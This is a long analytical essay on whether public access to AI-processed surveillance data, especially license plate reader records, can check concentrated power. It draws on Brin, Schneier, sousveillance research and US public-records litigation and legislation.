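# Public access to AI-processed surveillance data as a check on concentrated power

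## What would the public be given access to?

Police forces, border agencies and private firms record much of what people do in public and online, and software makes a growing share of those recordings searchable. AI-processed surveillance data means records of people's movements, faces, messages or behaviour that software has made searchable or drawn conclusions from. Usually only the bodies that collect the data, and their partners, can see it. Some writers think the public should also be able to see the data, or at least how its holders use it, so that people can monitor those who monitor them. The American author David Brin calls this reciprocal transparency. The usual objection is that opening the files would mostly expose the people recorded in them.

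The effects of public access depend heavily on which part of the data is opened, though both camps tend to talk about "the data" as one thing. The automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a good example. It uses a camera and software to read the plate of every passing vehicle and store it with the time, the place and a description of the vehicle. The best-known American supplier is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. About 7,000 law enforcement agencies use its network, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your…* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that agencies in 49 states can search and share Flock's data.

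### One car, from camera to deletion

When a car passes a licence plate camera, the camera photographs it, and software finds the plate in the image and converts its characters into text. A report from the US Office of Justice Programs describes this process as a series of algorithms whose quality determines the accuracy of the whole system. Where it can, the software also reads the car's make, colour, body type and distinguishing features, according to Flock's guide *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes in its reference page *Automated License Plate Readers* that these features can include damage and bumper stickers, and that the photograph sometimes shows the driver and passengers. The system adds the time and location to produce a raw capture, and it does this for every car, whether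 or not the car is under suspicion.

The software then compares the plate with a "hotlist" of plates that police are looking for, such as those of stolen cars, and alerts an officer if it finds a match. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), explains in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the system checks the issuing state as well as the plate and discards low-confidence reads, and that the officer should still confirm the plate by eye before acting. When EFF examined data from 63 California agencies in 2021, it found that 0.05% of captures, or one in two thousand, matched a hotlist when they were taken.

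The other 1,999 also go into the database, which is usually on a vendor's servers. Officers search it without a warrant, by full or partial plate, by a description of the vehicle, or by an address to see which cars were near it. An agency can also give other agencies continuous access to its database. In San Jose, California, which has nearly 500 cameras, the city's police ran 261,711 searches in just over a year to June 2025. Over the same period, other California agencies searched San Jose's database nearly 4 million times, by EFF's account, or about fifteen times for each search by the city's own police. An audit log records who ran each search, when, what they searched for, and the reason they gave.

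Finally, the system deletes the capture. In August 2026 Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep the period they had and police can preserve captures as evidence for longer. EFF found periods elsewhere ranging from three minutes to several years, and US border checkpoints store their plate data for 15 years. Retention limits protect drivers, but they also restrict outside scrutiny. If an agency with a seven-day archive takes a month to answer a records request, the requested captures will be gone unless it set them aside when the request came in.

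### What AI has added

Plate reading is fairly old technology, but by 2026 newer tools let police search with much vaguer descriptions. Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, describes a tool that takes searches in ordinary language, such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat." It searches video as well as plate records, can include cameras shared by other agencies or businesses, and can alert the user to new matches. Flock says that it does not use facial recognition, but 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reviewed search data and found that police had used the feature at least hundreds of times to look for people on foot or otherwise apart from any vehicle, sometimes by race or by signs of political affiliation.

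Other systems do match faces. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that American cities are adding real-time facial recognition to their camera networks. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans that check passing faces against lists of suspects, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six AI systems in six countries.

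Software also draws conclusions about behaviour. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) points to Flock's "convoy search", which finds vehicles that cameras often record together and so suggests who associates with whom. Tau and Burke (2025) found in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* that a US Border Patrol algorithm uses a car's origin, destination and route to decide whether to flag it as suspicious. Agents pass the tip to local police, who find a traffic offence to justify a stop. In 2022 Texas deputies pulled over Alek Schott, a Houston man who had driven to a town nearer the border for a business meeting and stayed the night. They held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched the car and found nothing.

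It is hard to say how often such flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the method found contraband 85% of the time once the agent had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure that was based on plate patterns alone. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route.

### The cost of following someone

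Tailing a car used to take a team, which limited how many cars anyone tailed. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that covertly following one car costs $275 an hour, or $184,800 over 28 days, for five agents at about $50 an hour each and five vehicles at about $5 an hour each. Tracking the same car by GPS for 28 days costs $240, or 36 cents an hour. That covers two agents for an hour to install the tracker, two for an hour to remove it, and a $40 monthly service fee. Tailing the car therefore costs 770 times as much. The estimate leaves out the price of equipment, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

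A plate reader doesn't need someone to choose a target, as a GPS tracker does. It costs about the same to run for a hundred passing cars as for ten thousand, so the cost per driver falls towards zero as traffic grows. Bankston and Soltani make this point about mass tracking in general.

Their figures cover the collection of location data but, by design, not the labour of going through it afterwards. For years that labour limited surveillance, because a city could store far more footage than its staff could watch. AI removes much of that labour. A police operator in Elk Grove, quoted on Flock Safety's product page, describes looking through 6,000 results for one car before the plain-language tool, and getting three with it. Flock chose that testimonial, but Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) gives a similar account of another Flock tool,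 which brings up a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds.

American judges have begun to recognize that people lose a protection when surveillance becomes easier. In a 2012 case about GPS tracking, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The Supreme Court of the United States built on that reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which held that police conduct a search under the Constitution when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google. Stored records let officers reconstruct anyone's past movements without first picking a suspect, which the Court called a "virtual panopticon". The ruling concerns phones and does not settle whether using license plate readers is also a search.

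### Four things that "access" can mean

Releasing the raw captures would expose drivers' movements but reveal little about the people who run the system, except when their own cars passed a camera. Flock's plate data contains no names or addresses, as Lieberman stresses, but this gives drivers limited protection. A plate stays the same from day to day, so repeated sightings show where its owner sleeps, works and worships. Anyone who knows a neighbour's or former partner's plate could identify that person's record immediately.

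An inference is a conclusion that software draws from captures, such as an identity, a travel pattern, or a risk score. Publishing inferences about named people would expose them more than publishing the captures, because the software has already interpreted them, and it would also spread the software's mistakes. In Aurora, Colorado, a system wrongly matched a family's car to a stolen motorcycle from another state, and the family later settled for $1.9 million. Inferences also reveal something about the watcher, but mainly in bulk. For example, a few thousand flags on drivers might show that the Border Patrol treats a quick trip to the border as grounds for suspicion.

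Audit logs show which officers and agencies searched the data. According to EFF, a police chief in Georgia ran more than 600 searches on an ex-partner and the ex-partner's teenage child. A log can show a pattern like that, while raw captures would show only where the family's car had been. But a log also records what each officer searched for, so releasing it unredacted would expose the victims' license plates along with the officer's name. The reasons recorded for searches are also weak evidence, because officers often write only "investigation" and some have typed "LOL".

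System-level disclosure describes a system as a whole: what it can do, who supplies it, where it runs, how often people use it and how often it errs. It exposes the institution but almost no individuals. Its weakness is that the figures depend on what someone chooses to count. Langley reports fewer than nine errors per million Flock alerts, while EFF cites a 2026 report that found inaccuracies in 71% of Flock alerts in one California town. The town may be unusual, but both figures could also be correct, because Langley counts only reported errors and so misses any bad alert that an officer dismisses without reporting.

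### Five routes

A record can be released in different ways, and the method affects what the public sees. With open publication, an agency posts material for everyone without waiting for a request. More than 1,500 of the 7,000 agencies on Flock's network, about a fifth, have put up a "transparency portal" that shows the agency's policy, retention period, sharing partners and search activity. Langley describes the portals as being "in your agency's own words", which appeals to police departments but is also why an outsider might want something more.

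A freedom of information (FOI) law lets anyone request records that public bodies hold, subject to exemptions. The requester chooses what to ask for, but the agency still has considerable control over what it releases. Tau and Burke used these laws while investigating the Border Patrol. They obtained dozens of camera permits from Arizona and Michigan and, from one Texas county, more than 70 pages of group chats between federal agents and Texas deputies. Other border states, including California, gave them no documents. The Border Patrol's parent agency also told local governments in Arizona and Texas to withhold records.

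A person might instead see only their own record. Google users could open a "Timeline" of everywhere their phone had been, as the Supreme Court of the United States noted. Drivers rarely have anything comparable. Asked whether motorists can request images of their own vehicle, the police chiefs' association IACP says that most jurisdictions restrict access to the data. Letting people see only their own records exposes nobody else, provided the data holder checks who is asking, though shared cars can complicate this. It also gives each person a very narrow view. A driver could learn that cameras recorded their car forty times last month without learning whether police search some neighbourhoods more than others.

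Approved researchers could look for that kind of pattern under conditions that protect individuals' identities. *Closing the Blinds*, MRSC's legal guide for Washington State's local governments, explains that the state's 2026 statute closes license plate data to ordinary requesters but makes an exception for bona fide research without individually identifiable information. The public would then depend on the researchers to ask awkward questions and publish what they find.

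The last route is a leak, in which someone discloses records without the permission of the body that holds them. Leaks range from an insider releasing a policy memo that embarrasses an agency to a thief taking everything. In 2019 attackers broke into Perceptics, which supplied plate readers to US Customs and Border Protection, and license plates and face prints ended up on the dark web. No official redacts a leak beforehand, so the same file can expose both an agency's secrets and drivers' private information.

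### Why surveillance capacity might concentrate power

Power is concentrated when a few people or bodies can act on everyone else without effective checks. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count this among the systemic risks of AI and warn that AI-enabled surveillance could support authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people. AI can concentrate power by reducing the number of people needed for surveillance. A government that needs a large team to follow one opponent has to choose its targets, pay the team and rely on its members to go along. If software tracks people instead, a small office can watch a whole city, and fewer people are in a position to refuse.

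The clearest case is Moscow, which introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system in its metro, as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting, according to reports that Sania and colleagues collected. Many past protesters also reported arrests before major holidays, when no protest was under way. Sania and colleagues argue that democracies share some of these features, and that a scattered network like Flock's is hard to control in its own way, because the company, the police and the private camera owners can each treat misuse as someone else's responsibility.

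Their study shows that this can happen, but not how often. They picked six systems and looked for features that help authoritarian practices, leaving the features that restrain such practices for later work. Opponents can also challenge a scattered network in many places. TechSpot reports a campaign group's count of 214 American cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, although the company says that new city contracts still outnumber the losses by about ten to one. The network can also help the people it watches. Langley credits it with detecting over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars in a single month. Even if all of that is true, it doesn't settle who checks the people running the searches.

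We can test whether public access provides such a check by looking for constraint, meaning an observable change in what a watcher does or is allowed to do: a sanction, a cancelled contract, a new legal limit or a changed practice. We also need to establish what caused the change. In August 2026 the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees over misuse of Flock cameras. The firings count as constraint, but Rankin and Lauer report that the department learned of the misuse from the vendor's internal audit tool, so they can't be attributed to public access. For each release of surveillance records, we therefore need to ask which kind of access produces constraint, by which route, and who is exposed.

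## Why might public access check concentrated power, and why might it fail?

The best-known argument for letting the public monitor those who run surveillance comes from Brin, in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the opening chapter of the 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. Brin imagines two cities of the near future where tiny cameras sit on every lamp post and rooftop and street crime has nearly vanished. In one city, the cameras send their images only to police headquarters, where officers use image-processing software to look for offences and perhaps for dissent. In the other, any resident can view any camera in town on a wristwatch. Residents can also watch officers book suspects at the police station and check that staff in the camera control room are watching only for crime.

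Both cities have the same cameras and differ only in who can watch. When an officer in the open city arrests a teenage shoplifter, the officer takes great care to respect the teenager's rights, because any number of strangers may be watching. Brin is relying on deterrence. He expects officials to behave better when they think other people can see them, without anyone having to file a complaint or win a lawsuit.

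### Why Brin would not simply ban the cameras

Brin doesn't think a city without cameras is possible, though many readers would prefer one. By 1998 engineers could fit a video unit into a package smaller than a sugar cube, and Brin expected the rich, the police and the technically skilled to go on using such devices whatever the law said. He quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein's line that the chief effect of privacy laws is to "make the bugs smaller". Officials in the police-only city might even convince people that the cameras had gone, after replacing them with ones too small to notice. A privacy law would then bind ordinary people and leave only the powerful able to watch. Brin's remedy is reciprocal transparency, which accepts the cameras but lets the public watch the people who use them.

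Brin argues that public access could protect privacy too, using a restaurant as an example. Diners could stare at one another but seldom do, partly because they would be caught and embarrassed. If a regulator put paper screens between the tables, a diner could poke a hole in one and stare without being caught.

The restaurant example works because diners can see who is looking at them, but people can't see who is searching a camera archive from home. Brin raises this problem without resolving it, and asks whether people might one day run search programs that alert them to their watchers. With license plate readers, the closest equivalent to seeing the watcher is the audit log, which shows who looked. Brin quotes the magazine editor Kevin Kelly asking for "more knowledge about who's watching you", which is close to a request for audit logs, but residents of the open city mostly get raw captures.

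The chapter also leaves open whether convicted felons should be able to use the cameras, given that they could follow someone home, and whether anyone should be able to have software pick one face out of a crowd. By mid-1998, Britain was already testing 140 cameras that compared pedestrians' faces with pictures of known felons. Brin admits that either city would be hard to get used to.

In a 2013 essay for the economics website Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling interprets Brin's book to mean that liberty depends on an accountable state rather than a weak one. In this reading, weak governments invite dictators because a charismatic leader can use an emergency as an excuse to claim new powers, as in Germany in 1933. Brin also lists surveillance as one of tyranny's usual methods, alongside indoctrination, terror, informers and tricking people into working for the regime, and doubts that surveillance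 is much of a threat without the others. On this view, a government can keep its cameras as long as citizens can see how it uses them and punish misuse.

### Schneier's exponent

Security specialist Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that this bargain ignores how much power each side already has. A police officer who stops someone and takes their ID can search databases for the name, create a record, or put the person on a watch list. The person can ask for the officer's ID in return, but will gain nothing comparable from it. Schneier compares existing power to an exponent because the more power someone has, the more extra power they get from the same new information.

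Schneier gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose surveillance yields 10 units of information, the police have an exponent of 2 and a citizen has an exponent of 1. The information is then worth 10² = 100 to the police and 10¹ = 10 to the citizen. The table applies these values to the four situations in a matrix that Kling adapts from Brin's book.

| Who has surveillance technology | Name in the matrix | Worth to police | Worth to citizen | Police advantage |
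|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government only | Oppression | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Government and citizens | Transparent society | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Citizens only | Unstable government | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Neither | Privacy utopia | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, giving citizens access closes a tenth of the gap, while keeping the technology from everyone closes all of it. Brin compares the open city with the police-only city, and the open city is better. But it is far worse than a city that never collects the data, and Schneier treats installing cameras as a decision officials can still refuse. Brin and Schneier therefore disagree less about the value of openness than about whether limits on surveillance can hold.

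The exponent also matters for people outside government. If a city published its raw captures, its police would learn nothing because they already have them, but employers, data brokers and stalkers would learn a great deal, and whoever had the best software would learn the most. The economists Brin cites generally favoured transparency, but similarly warned that opening information flows unevenly could give one side an unfair advantage during the transition.

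Schneier concludes that forcing government to be open narrows the difference in power between officials and citizens, while forcing ordinary people to be open widens it. He therefore supports open-government laws and wants cameras pointed at police and at offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but opposes surveillance of everyone without a warrant.

The essay's main example is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested in 2005 over a shooting. A detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. By Crespo's account, the detective had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer. The recording exposed hardly anyone except a public official at work. After the defence produced it, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

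### Brin's reply

Brin counters in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that if powerful people gain more from information, they also gain more from secrets, so a secretive society suits them even better. Brin adds that citizens can raise their own exponent by joining organizations that pool their influence, and can benefit when elites fight each other, as regulators do with tycoons. In the invented numbers above, a campaign group with an exponent of 1.7 would get about 50 from the same 10 units, which would cut the police advantage from 90 to about 50.

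Pooling is a good answer, but it works better for some records than others. A civil liberties group with enough staff and software could go through a million audit log entries and find officers who keep looking up the same plate. The group would learn much less about the police from a million drivers' movements, and publishing those movements would expose the drivers whatever the group found.

Brin also asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to deserve scrutiny, and argues that elites would write the definitions and then exploit every exception. A rule can avoid some of this difficulty by applying to roles instead of people. It could cover an officer's on-duty searches of a plate database, which use public power, but not the same officer's drive to the dentist. FOI laws already draw a similar, rough line by covering records that public bodies hold. Private firms are harder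 to classify, since a company like Flock Safety can run much of a police surveillance network without being a public body.

Officials can misuse privacy exceptions even where the line is clear. Brin noted in 1998 that officials sometimes cite privacy to refuse freedom of information requests, and the Border Patrol's parent agency has since told local governments to withhold plate reader records. Schneier's rule would need a safeguard to stop agencies from using drivers' privacy to hide their own conduct.

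Brin goes too far in saying that privacy rules "never work". American cities have cancelled plate reader contracts, and the Supreme Court has made police treat a request for someone's phone location history as a search. Brin could answer that nobody can count hidden cameras or secret searches, but that is a reason to combine limits with openness. A rule against searching without cause will do little unless someone outside the police can check the searches. Brin also says in the reply, without citing a case, that judges throw out arrests of people who film the police "every time".

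Brin's best point is that a rule nobody can inspect may protect only the people who break it. This supports opening control rooms, contracts and search logs, but it doesn't show that drivers' movements must be public too. On that question, Schneier's argument is stronger.

### Watching from below

Brin noticed that Schneier's essay ends by praising citizens who record officials, and took this as a concession. In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) call this practice "sousveillance", a word they built from the French for "below" and "to watch". They define it as people using surveillance technology to observe those in authority, with the aim of making the watcher and the watched more equal. They are wary of relying on regulation because it leaves the recordings with outside bodies over which individuals have little power.

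Sousveillance, such as a bystander filming an arrest, creates a new record instead of relying on access to official data. The bystander doesn't need permission to use a police archive, and no official can edit the footage before the bystander sees it. Sousveillance can also be selective, since the bystander can film the arrest without recording the rest of the street.

In 2001 Mann and a group of students tried this out in a Canadian shopping district, wearing cameras and displays into shops. In some shops, they first asked about the dark domes on the ceiling and secretly filmed the answers. One employee said the domes were temperature sensors, and the owner of a record store called them light fixtures. They then returned and played the recordings to staff. Mann and colleagues report that the places with the most surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewellery stores, objected most to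 customers' cameras. Staff often relented when the wearers claimed they were following a boss's orders or couldn't switch the camera off.

These street performances had no control group and no count of how often each reaction occurred, so they can't establish a general rule. They do suggest that staff minded the challenge to their authority more than the pictures. They also show that a worn camera records the clerk or guard in front of it but misses the people elsewhere who wrote the store's policy. Similarly, a bystander can film a police stop but not the database search that led to it. To examine that search, outsiders need either the agency's records or the monitoring tools that some citizens now build for themselves.

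### Four steps from a record to a penalty

A recording restrains people only if someone reviews it, finds the abuse, and publicizes it, and a body with power then imposes consequences on the person or agency responsible. In 1991 George Holliday filmed Los Angeles police beating Rodney King, and broadcasters showed the tape. Mann and colleagues recount that the uproar led to a trial of the officers and a serious debate about police brutality. The state trial brought no convictions, and two of the officers were convicted only after a second, federal trial in 1993. Crespo's recording, by contrast, went straight into a court case, so it could have consequences before any newspaper reported on it.

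Public access leads to a penalty only if several steps succeed in turn, so the chance of a penalty is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose, using made-up figures, that there is a 0.5 chance that anyone looks at the relevant record, a 0.4 chance that they then find the abuse, a 0.5 chance that they then get it publicized, and a 0.2 chance that a court, council or employer then acts. The chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, or one in fifty.

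AI could help a lot with looking and finding. Suppose that software reads every record and spots 80% of the abuses, which raises the chances of looking and finding to 1.0 and 0.8. The overall chance is then 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, four times as high. But even software that caught every abuse could raise it only to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the chances of publicity and punishment stayed the same. A city could get the same fourfold gain without AI by raising the chance of a penalty from 0.2 to 0.8, for instance by giving an independent inspector the power to suspend officers' access.

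The chances that a discovered abuse is publicized or punished may also change as outsiders find more abuses. Under the original figures, outsiders find 200 of 1,000 abuses, publicize 100 and see 20 punished. With AI they find 800, but if newspapers and campaigners still have room for only 100 cases, only 20 abuses are punished. The chances could instead rise, because a council that ignores one bad search may find it harder to ignore 800.

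Even a small chance of punishment can deter abuse. Suppose an officer values looking up an ex-partner at 5 units and would lose 100 if punished. At a 2% risk of punishment, the expected loss is 2, so the search looks worthwhile. At 8%, the expected loss is 8, and an officer who weighs the two would not search. Brin's open city depends on this effect, which requires officers to know that the risk has risen and to face a penalty if caught. If the public can only watch, officials have little to fear except embarrassment.

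The six government AI systems that Sania and colleagues compared give a rough idea of how much the last step matters. Pilot results are public for three: Britain's facial recognition vans, Moscow's Sfera and SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud. Developers found that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch or who had non-Western nationalities, and the city dismantled it after a series of bias audits. The van and Sfera programmes are still expanding. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement work from its restrictions, so even if the public learned what the police do with Sfera, a regulator would have little to enforce.

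Six systems are too few to estimate how often disclosure leads to consequences, and Amsterdam's officials may have been unusually willing to act because they had worked with the outside evaluators. The statistical studies of FOI laws and open data are better suited to making that estimate. But the comparison shows that publishing results isn't enough to stop a system.

Openness can even help whoever runs the surveillance if it makes weak oversight look strong. Sania and colleagues call accountability processes that nobody meaningfully enforces "symbolic safeguards", and argue that these can give a system legitimacy without restraining it. One of their examples is Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommends people as targets. The military said that its analysts check whether each target meets the legal criteria, but investigative reports described analysts spending 20 seconds on a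 target, just to confirm that the target was male. Sania and colleagues also count Flock's search logs as symbolic safeguards, because officers enter vague reasons for their searches. Publishing such logs would make people more likely to look at them, but not much more likely to find anything.

### Could AI make government easier to understand?

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could help outsiders understand what government agencies do, a broader use than finding misconduct in surveillance records. Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to follow the experts' decisions. Caputo, a legal scholar, calls this the "capability-accountability trap". For example, a recent change to a single number in the US limit on fine-particle air pollution took three years, drew 700,000 public comments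 and produced a 200-page preamble.

Earlier reforms made agencies keep records, give reasons and disclose documents. Caputo thinks these rules do constrain agencies, but also encourage them to produce paperwork that will survive a legal challenge instead of making better decisions. As the paperwork grows, the advantage goes to companies and lobbies that can afford to read it. Schneier's exponent therefore applies to open government records too, since the right to see a file doesn't give everyone the means to use it.

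AI could narrow that difference by making it easier to get answers from a large file. Caputo proposes, for example, that congressional staff could ask in ordinary language which assumptions drive an agency's cost estimate, and how the estimate would change under different ones. The public could use a similar tool that links each explanation to the underlying document. Caputo says current models can already summarize complex documents and keep links to their sources, though agencies would have to measure and deal with the models' errors.

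Agencies would also need to explain their own AI. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and classify 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo proposes requiring agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system they use in an administrative action, recording its purpose, how they evaluate and monitor it, and which version is in use. If an update effectively changed the rule a system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had audited its systems against set standards, rather than on its expertise. A public dossier on a surveillance system would be system-level disclosure and need not reveal where any driver had been.

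All of this would help people find information, but Caputo says that understanding a decision is only a precondition for holding anyone accountable for it. Caputo adds that AI cannot make legislators oversee agencies if they are unwilling. It also cannot settle how much privacy to give up for security, which Caputo counts among the value judgments that need democratic approval. Caputo warns that AI could make such a choice look like a neutral calculation.

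An agency that controls the software that produces the explanations could also use it as propaganda without lying, for example by playing up the benefits of a camera network and mentioning the costs only briefly. Caputo suggests requiring agencies to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and having an independent body check samples of the software's output. In 2013, Kling raised a similar doubt about Brin's theory, arguing that a big government's propagandists could distort what the public sees. He guessed that Brin would prescribe still more transparency. That would help if outsiders could run their own software on the original records, but much less if they could see only the agency's summary.

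Government can also become easier to understand while power becomes more concentrated. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Caputo observes that the ruling makes it easier for the public to tell who is responsible for an agency's actions by concentrating more of that responsibility in the president. But agency heads who could once have refused an order now risk losing their jobs if they do.

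## What happened when license plate camera images became public records?

A few American cities have come close to Brin's open city by accident. Their public records laws predated their license plate cameras and didn't exempt the raw images, so anyone could request them. These cases are the closest thing to a test of what happens when the public can get the same images as the police.

### Minneapolis and the mayor's car

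In August 2012 a reporter at the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, asked the city's police for the recorded locations of several prominent people's cars. The newspaper then published an online map of 41 sightings of Mayor R.T. Rybak's city car, with dates and times, according to Privacy SOS, a privacy blog.

Nearly 80 requests had arrived by early November, according to the Star Tribune's *Cops move to protect license plate data* (2012). Many people asked about their own cars. Alex Peterson, a repossession agent, made the most requests, and he drove around the city with printouts showing where police cameras had recorded the cars he was after. A bounty hunter hoped to find a fugitive, and at least two people wanted the whole database. The city released it in December, with more than two million sightings of about 621,000 plates over 90 days.

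The full database also revealed police movements. Mark Pitts, who ran a data company, used it to map the daily routes of the city's eight or so mobile readers, according to the Star Tribune's *Data gurus dig into license plate trackers* (2012).

Minneapolis changed its practices after the first stories appeared. It cut its retention period from a year to 90 days, and the police began writing rules on who could search the database and planning a system to track searches. In the Star Tribune's *Rybak moves to temporarily block license plate data* (2012), the mayor said that the newspaper's stories, including the one about his own car, had made the issue clear to him, but he also asked the state to close the data to the public.

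In March 2013 Minnesota's commissioner of administration granted part of a request from Minneapolis to close license plate camera data to the public. The commissioner closed plate numbers, pictures, and the time and place of each sighting for every police force in the state, but refused to close camera locations, matches with police watch lists, and records of who ran each search and when. The commissioner refused partly because the city had offered no evidence that releasing this information would harm anyone, according to the Minnesota Department of Administration's *Request for Temporary Classification of Data Pursuant to Minnesota Statutes, section 13.06* (2013). Other laws could still keep some of it private.

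### What California's court decided

In 2012, the ACLU's Southern California branch and EFF asked the Los Angeles city police and county sheriff for one week of license plate scans, including the plate number, time and place of each scan. The police were scanning about 1.2 million cars a week and keeping the records for five years, while the sheriff's department was scanning up to 1.8 million plates a week and keeping the records for two years.

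Both agencies claimed that the scans were records of investigations and therefore exempt. The California Supreme Court disagreed in *American Civil Liberties Union Foundation of Southern California v. Superior Court* (2017). It reasoned that an investigation targets particular crimes, while the cameras scan everyone and police expect nearly all of the results to be irrelevant. If the scans were exempt, police could put one plate on their hotlist, scan every car in Los Angeles, and call all the results records of an investigation into that plate.

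In this ruling, which is often remembered as a victory for openness, the court also held that the public interest in withholding the raw scans clearly outweighed the interest in releasing them. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider whether the agencies could remove identifying details. The two groups eventually settled for one week of de-identified data, nearly three million entries, after six years of litigation by EFF's count.

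### Fifty requests in Washington State

Washington's public records law exempted red-light camera data but didn't mention license plate readers. In 2025 Jose Rodriguez, a tattoo artist in Walla Walla, requested Flock camera images and data from about 50 agencies in the state. He wanted to draw attention to possible abuse and to show cities that the cameras carried hidden legal costs. About three dozen agencies gave him the records, and he sued the ten cities that didn't, according to Gaitán, in *WA cities reconsider Flock traffic cameras*.

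Each request covered all of a city's cameras for a short period. Rodriguez asked Stanwood, a small city north of Seattle, for everything its cameras captured between 5 and 6 p.m. on 30 March 2025, and he asked nearby Sedro-Woolley for half an hour's worth. Stanwood paused its cameras in May, and the two cities asked a court to declare that they could refuse the requests.

The cities argued that images on Flock's servers became public records only when an officer downloaded them. They also argued that, even if the images were public records, they should be exempt as police intelligence or for the same reasons as traffic camera images. On 6 November Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski of Skagit County ruled against them. She reasoned that the images concerned the conduct of government, even while a company stored them, because the cities paid for them and used them for public safety. The intelligence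 exemption didn't apply because it covers information about specific cases, and these images weren't tied to one. The Daily Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act* (2025) quotes Neidzwski as saying that the data had "serious privacy implications", but that this wasn't the test for that exemption.

EFF points out that Sedro-Woolley owned the footage under its contract with Flock. If the cities had won, police could have kept almost any record from the public by storing it with a vendor.

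Rodriguez won the case but never got the pictures. 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records* reports that the system had deleted them after 30 days, while the cities' lawyers were still considering his requests.

InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license-plate cameras that could aid stalkers* describes how public access to Spokane County's camera records helped a local activist monitor a government contractor and gave a private investigator a way to trace a family. The activist, Jim Leighty, asked for every sighting over 12 days of a vehicle that a private company used to move immigration detainees to Tacoma. After nearly a month, he received one sighting. The county had first notified the company and called Leighty to check that he didn't mean to harm anyone. The investigator filed two requests while trying to find a parent who had fled another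 state with their children.

Spokane County tried to stop known abusers by checking requesters' names against protective orders, but people could also file requests anonymously. The most prominent stalking cases involved police officers rather than requesters. In Kansas, for example, a police chief tracked the plates of an ex-girlfriend and her boyfriend more than 200 times in five months. These cases are weak evidence that requesters posed little risk, because the raw captures were open only briefly and a victim might never learn how a stalker had found them.

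Washington's judges also disagreed with one another. In December a Pierce County judge held that images an agency hadn't kept were "transitory" and exempt. On 24 February 2026 Judge Joseph Wilson of Snohomish County ruled the other way in a case from Everett, a city with 71 plate readers. Everett's lawyer warned that a stalker could learn a target's routine, or an angry litigant could follow a judge's car. Wilson asked in reply, as Brin might have, whether the city could invade everybody's privacy while nobody else had access, according to The Daily Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026). The Everett Post's *Everett temporarily suspends license plate cameras* reports that the city's mayor had suspended the cameras by 26 February.

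### The law of 30 March 2026

The Washington State Legislature then exempted everything that plate readers collect from public records requests, except for research that doesn't identify individuals. Its *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), also called the Driver Privacy Act, took effect when Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 30 March 2026. Drivers can no longer use records requests to get even pictures of their own cars. MRSC reads the exemption as also covering plate reader data in emails and other files, and requests that people had already made.

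The law restricts the police as well. They may search only for stolen vehicles, missing or endangered people, people with outstanding warrants for serious offences, and vehicles linked to felonies or to gross misdemeanors such as stalking and drunk driving. They must delete captured data after 21 days, unless they need it as evidence or another exception applies. They may not use the system for immigration enforcement or to monitor protected speech, and may not collect data at schools, courts, places of worship, food banks, immigration facilities or clinics that provide protected health care. Deliberate misuse is a crime, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

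Agencies must also disclose more about how they use the cameras. Each must register its system with the state attorney general. By December 2027, each must start posting an annual report that lists its camera locations; the number of reads, searches with results and alerts; the stops, arrests and prosecutions that followed; and every government body that gained access to its data.

Audit logs must now include the type of offence and any case number behind each search. Agencies must keep these logs for two years, about 35 times as long as the usual limit for captures. Anyone can still request them, though agencies must partly redact identifiers such as plate numbers. Before the law, Everett and Arlington refused to give The Daily Herald their search logs because the cities had never opened them. Agencies must now obtain the logs from the vendor, which makes that excuse much harder to use.

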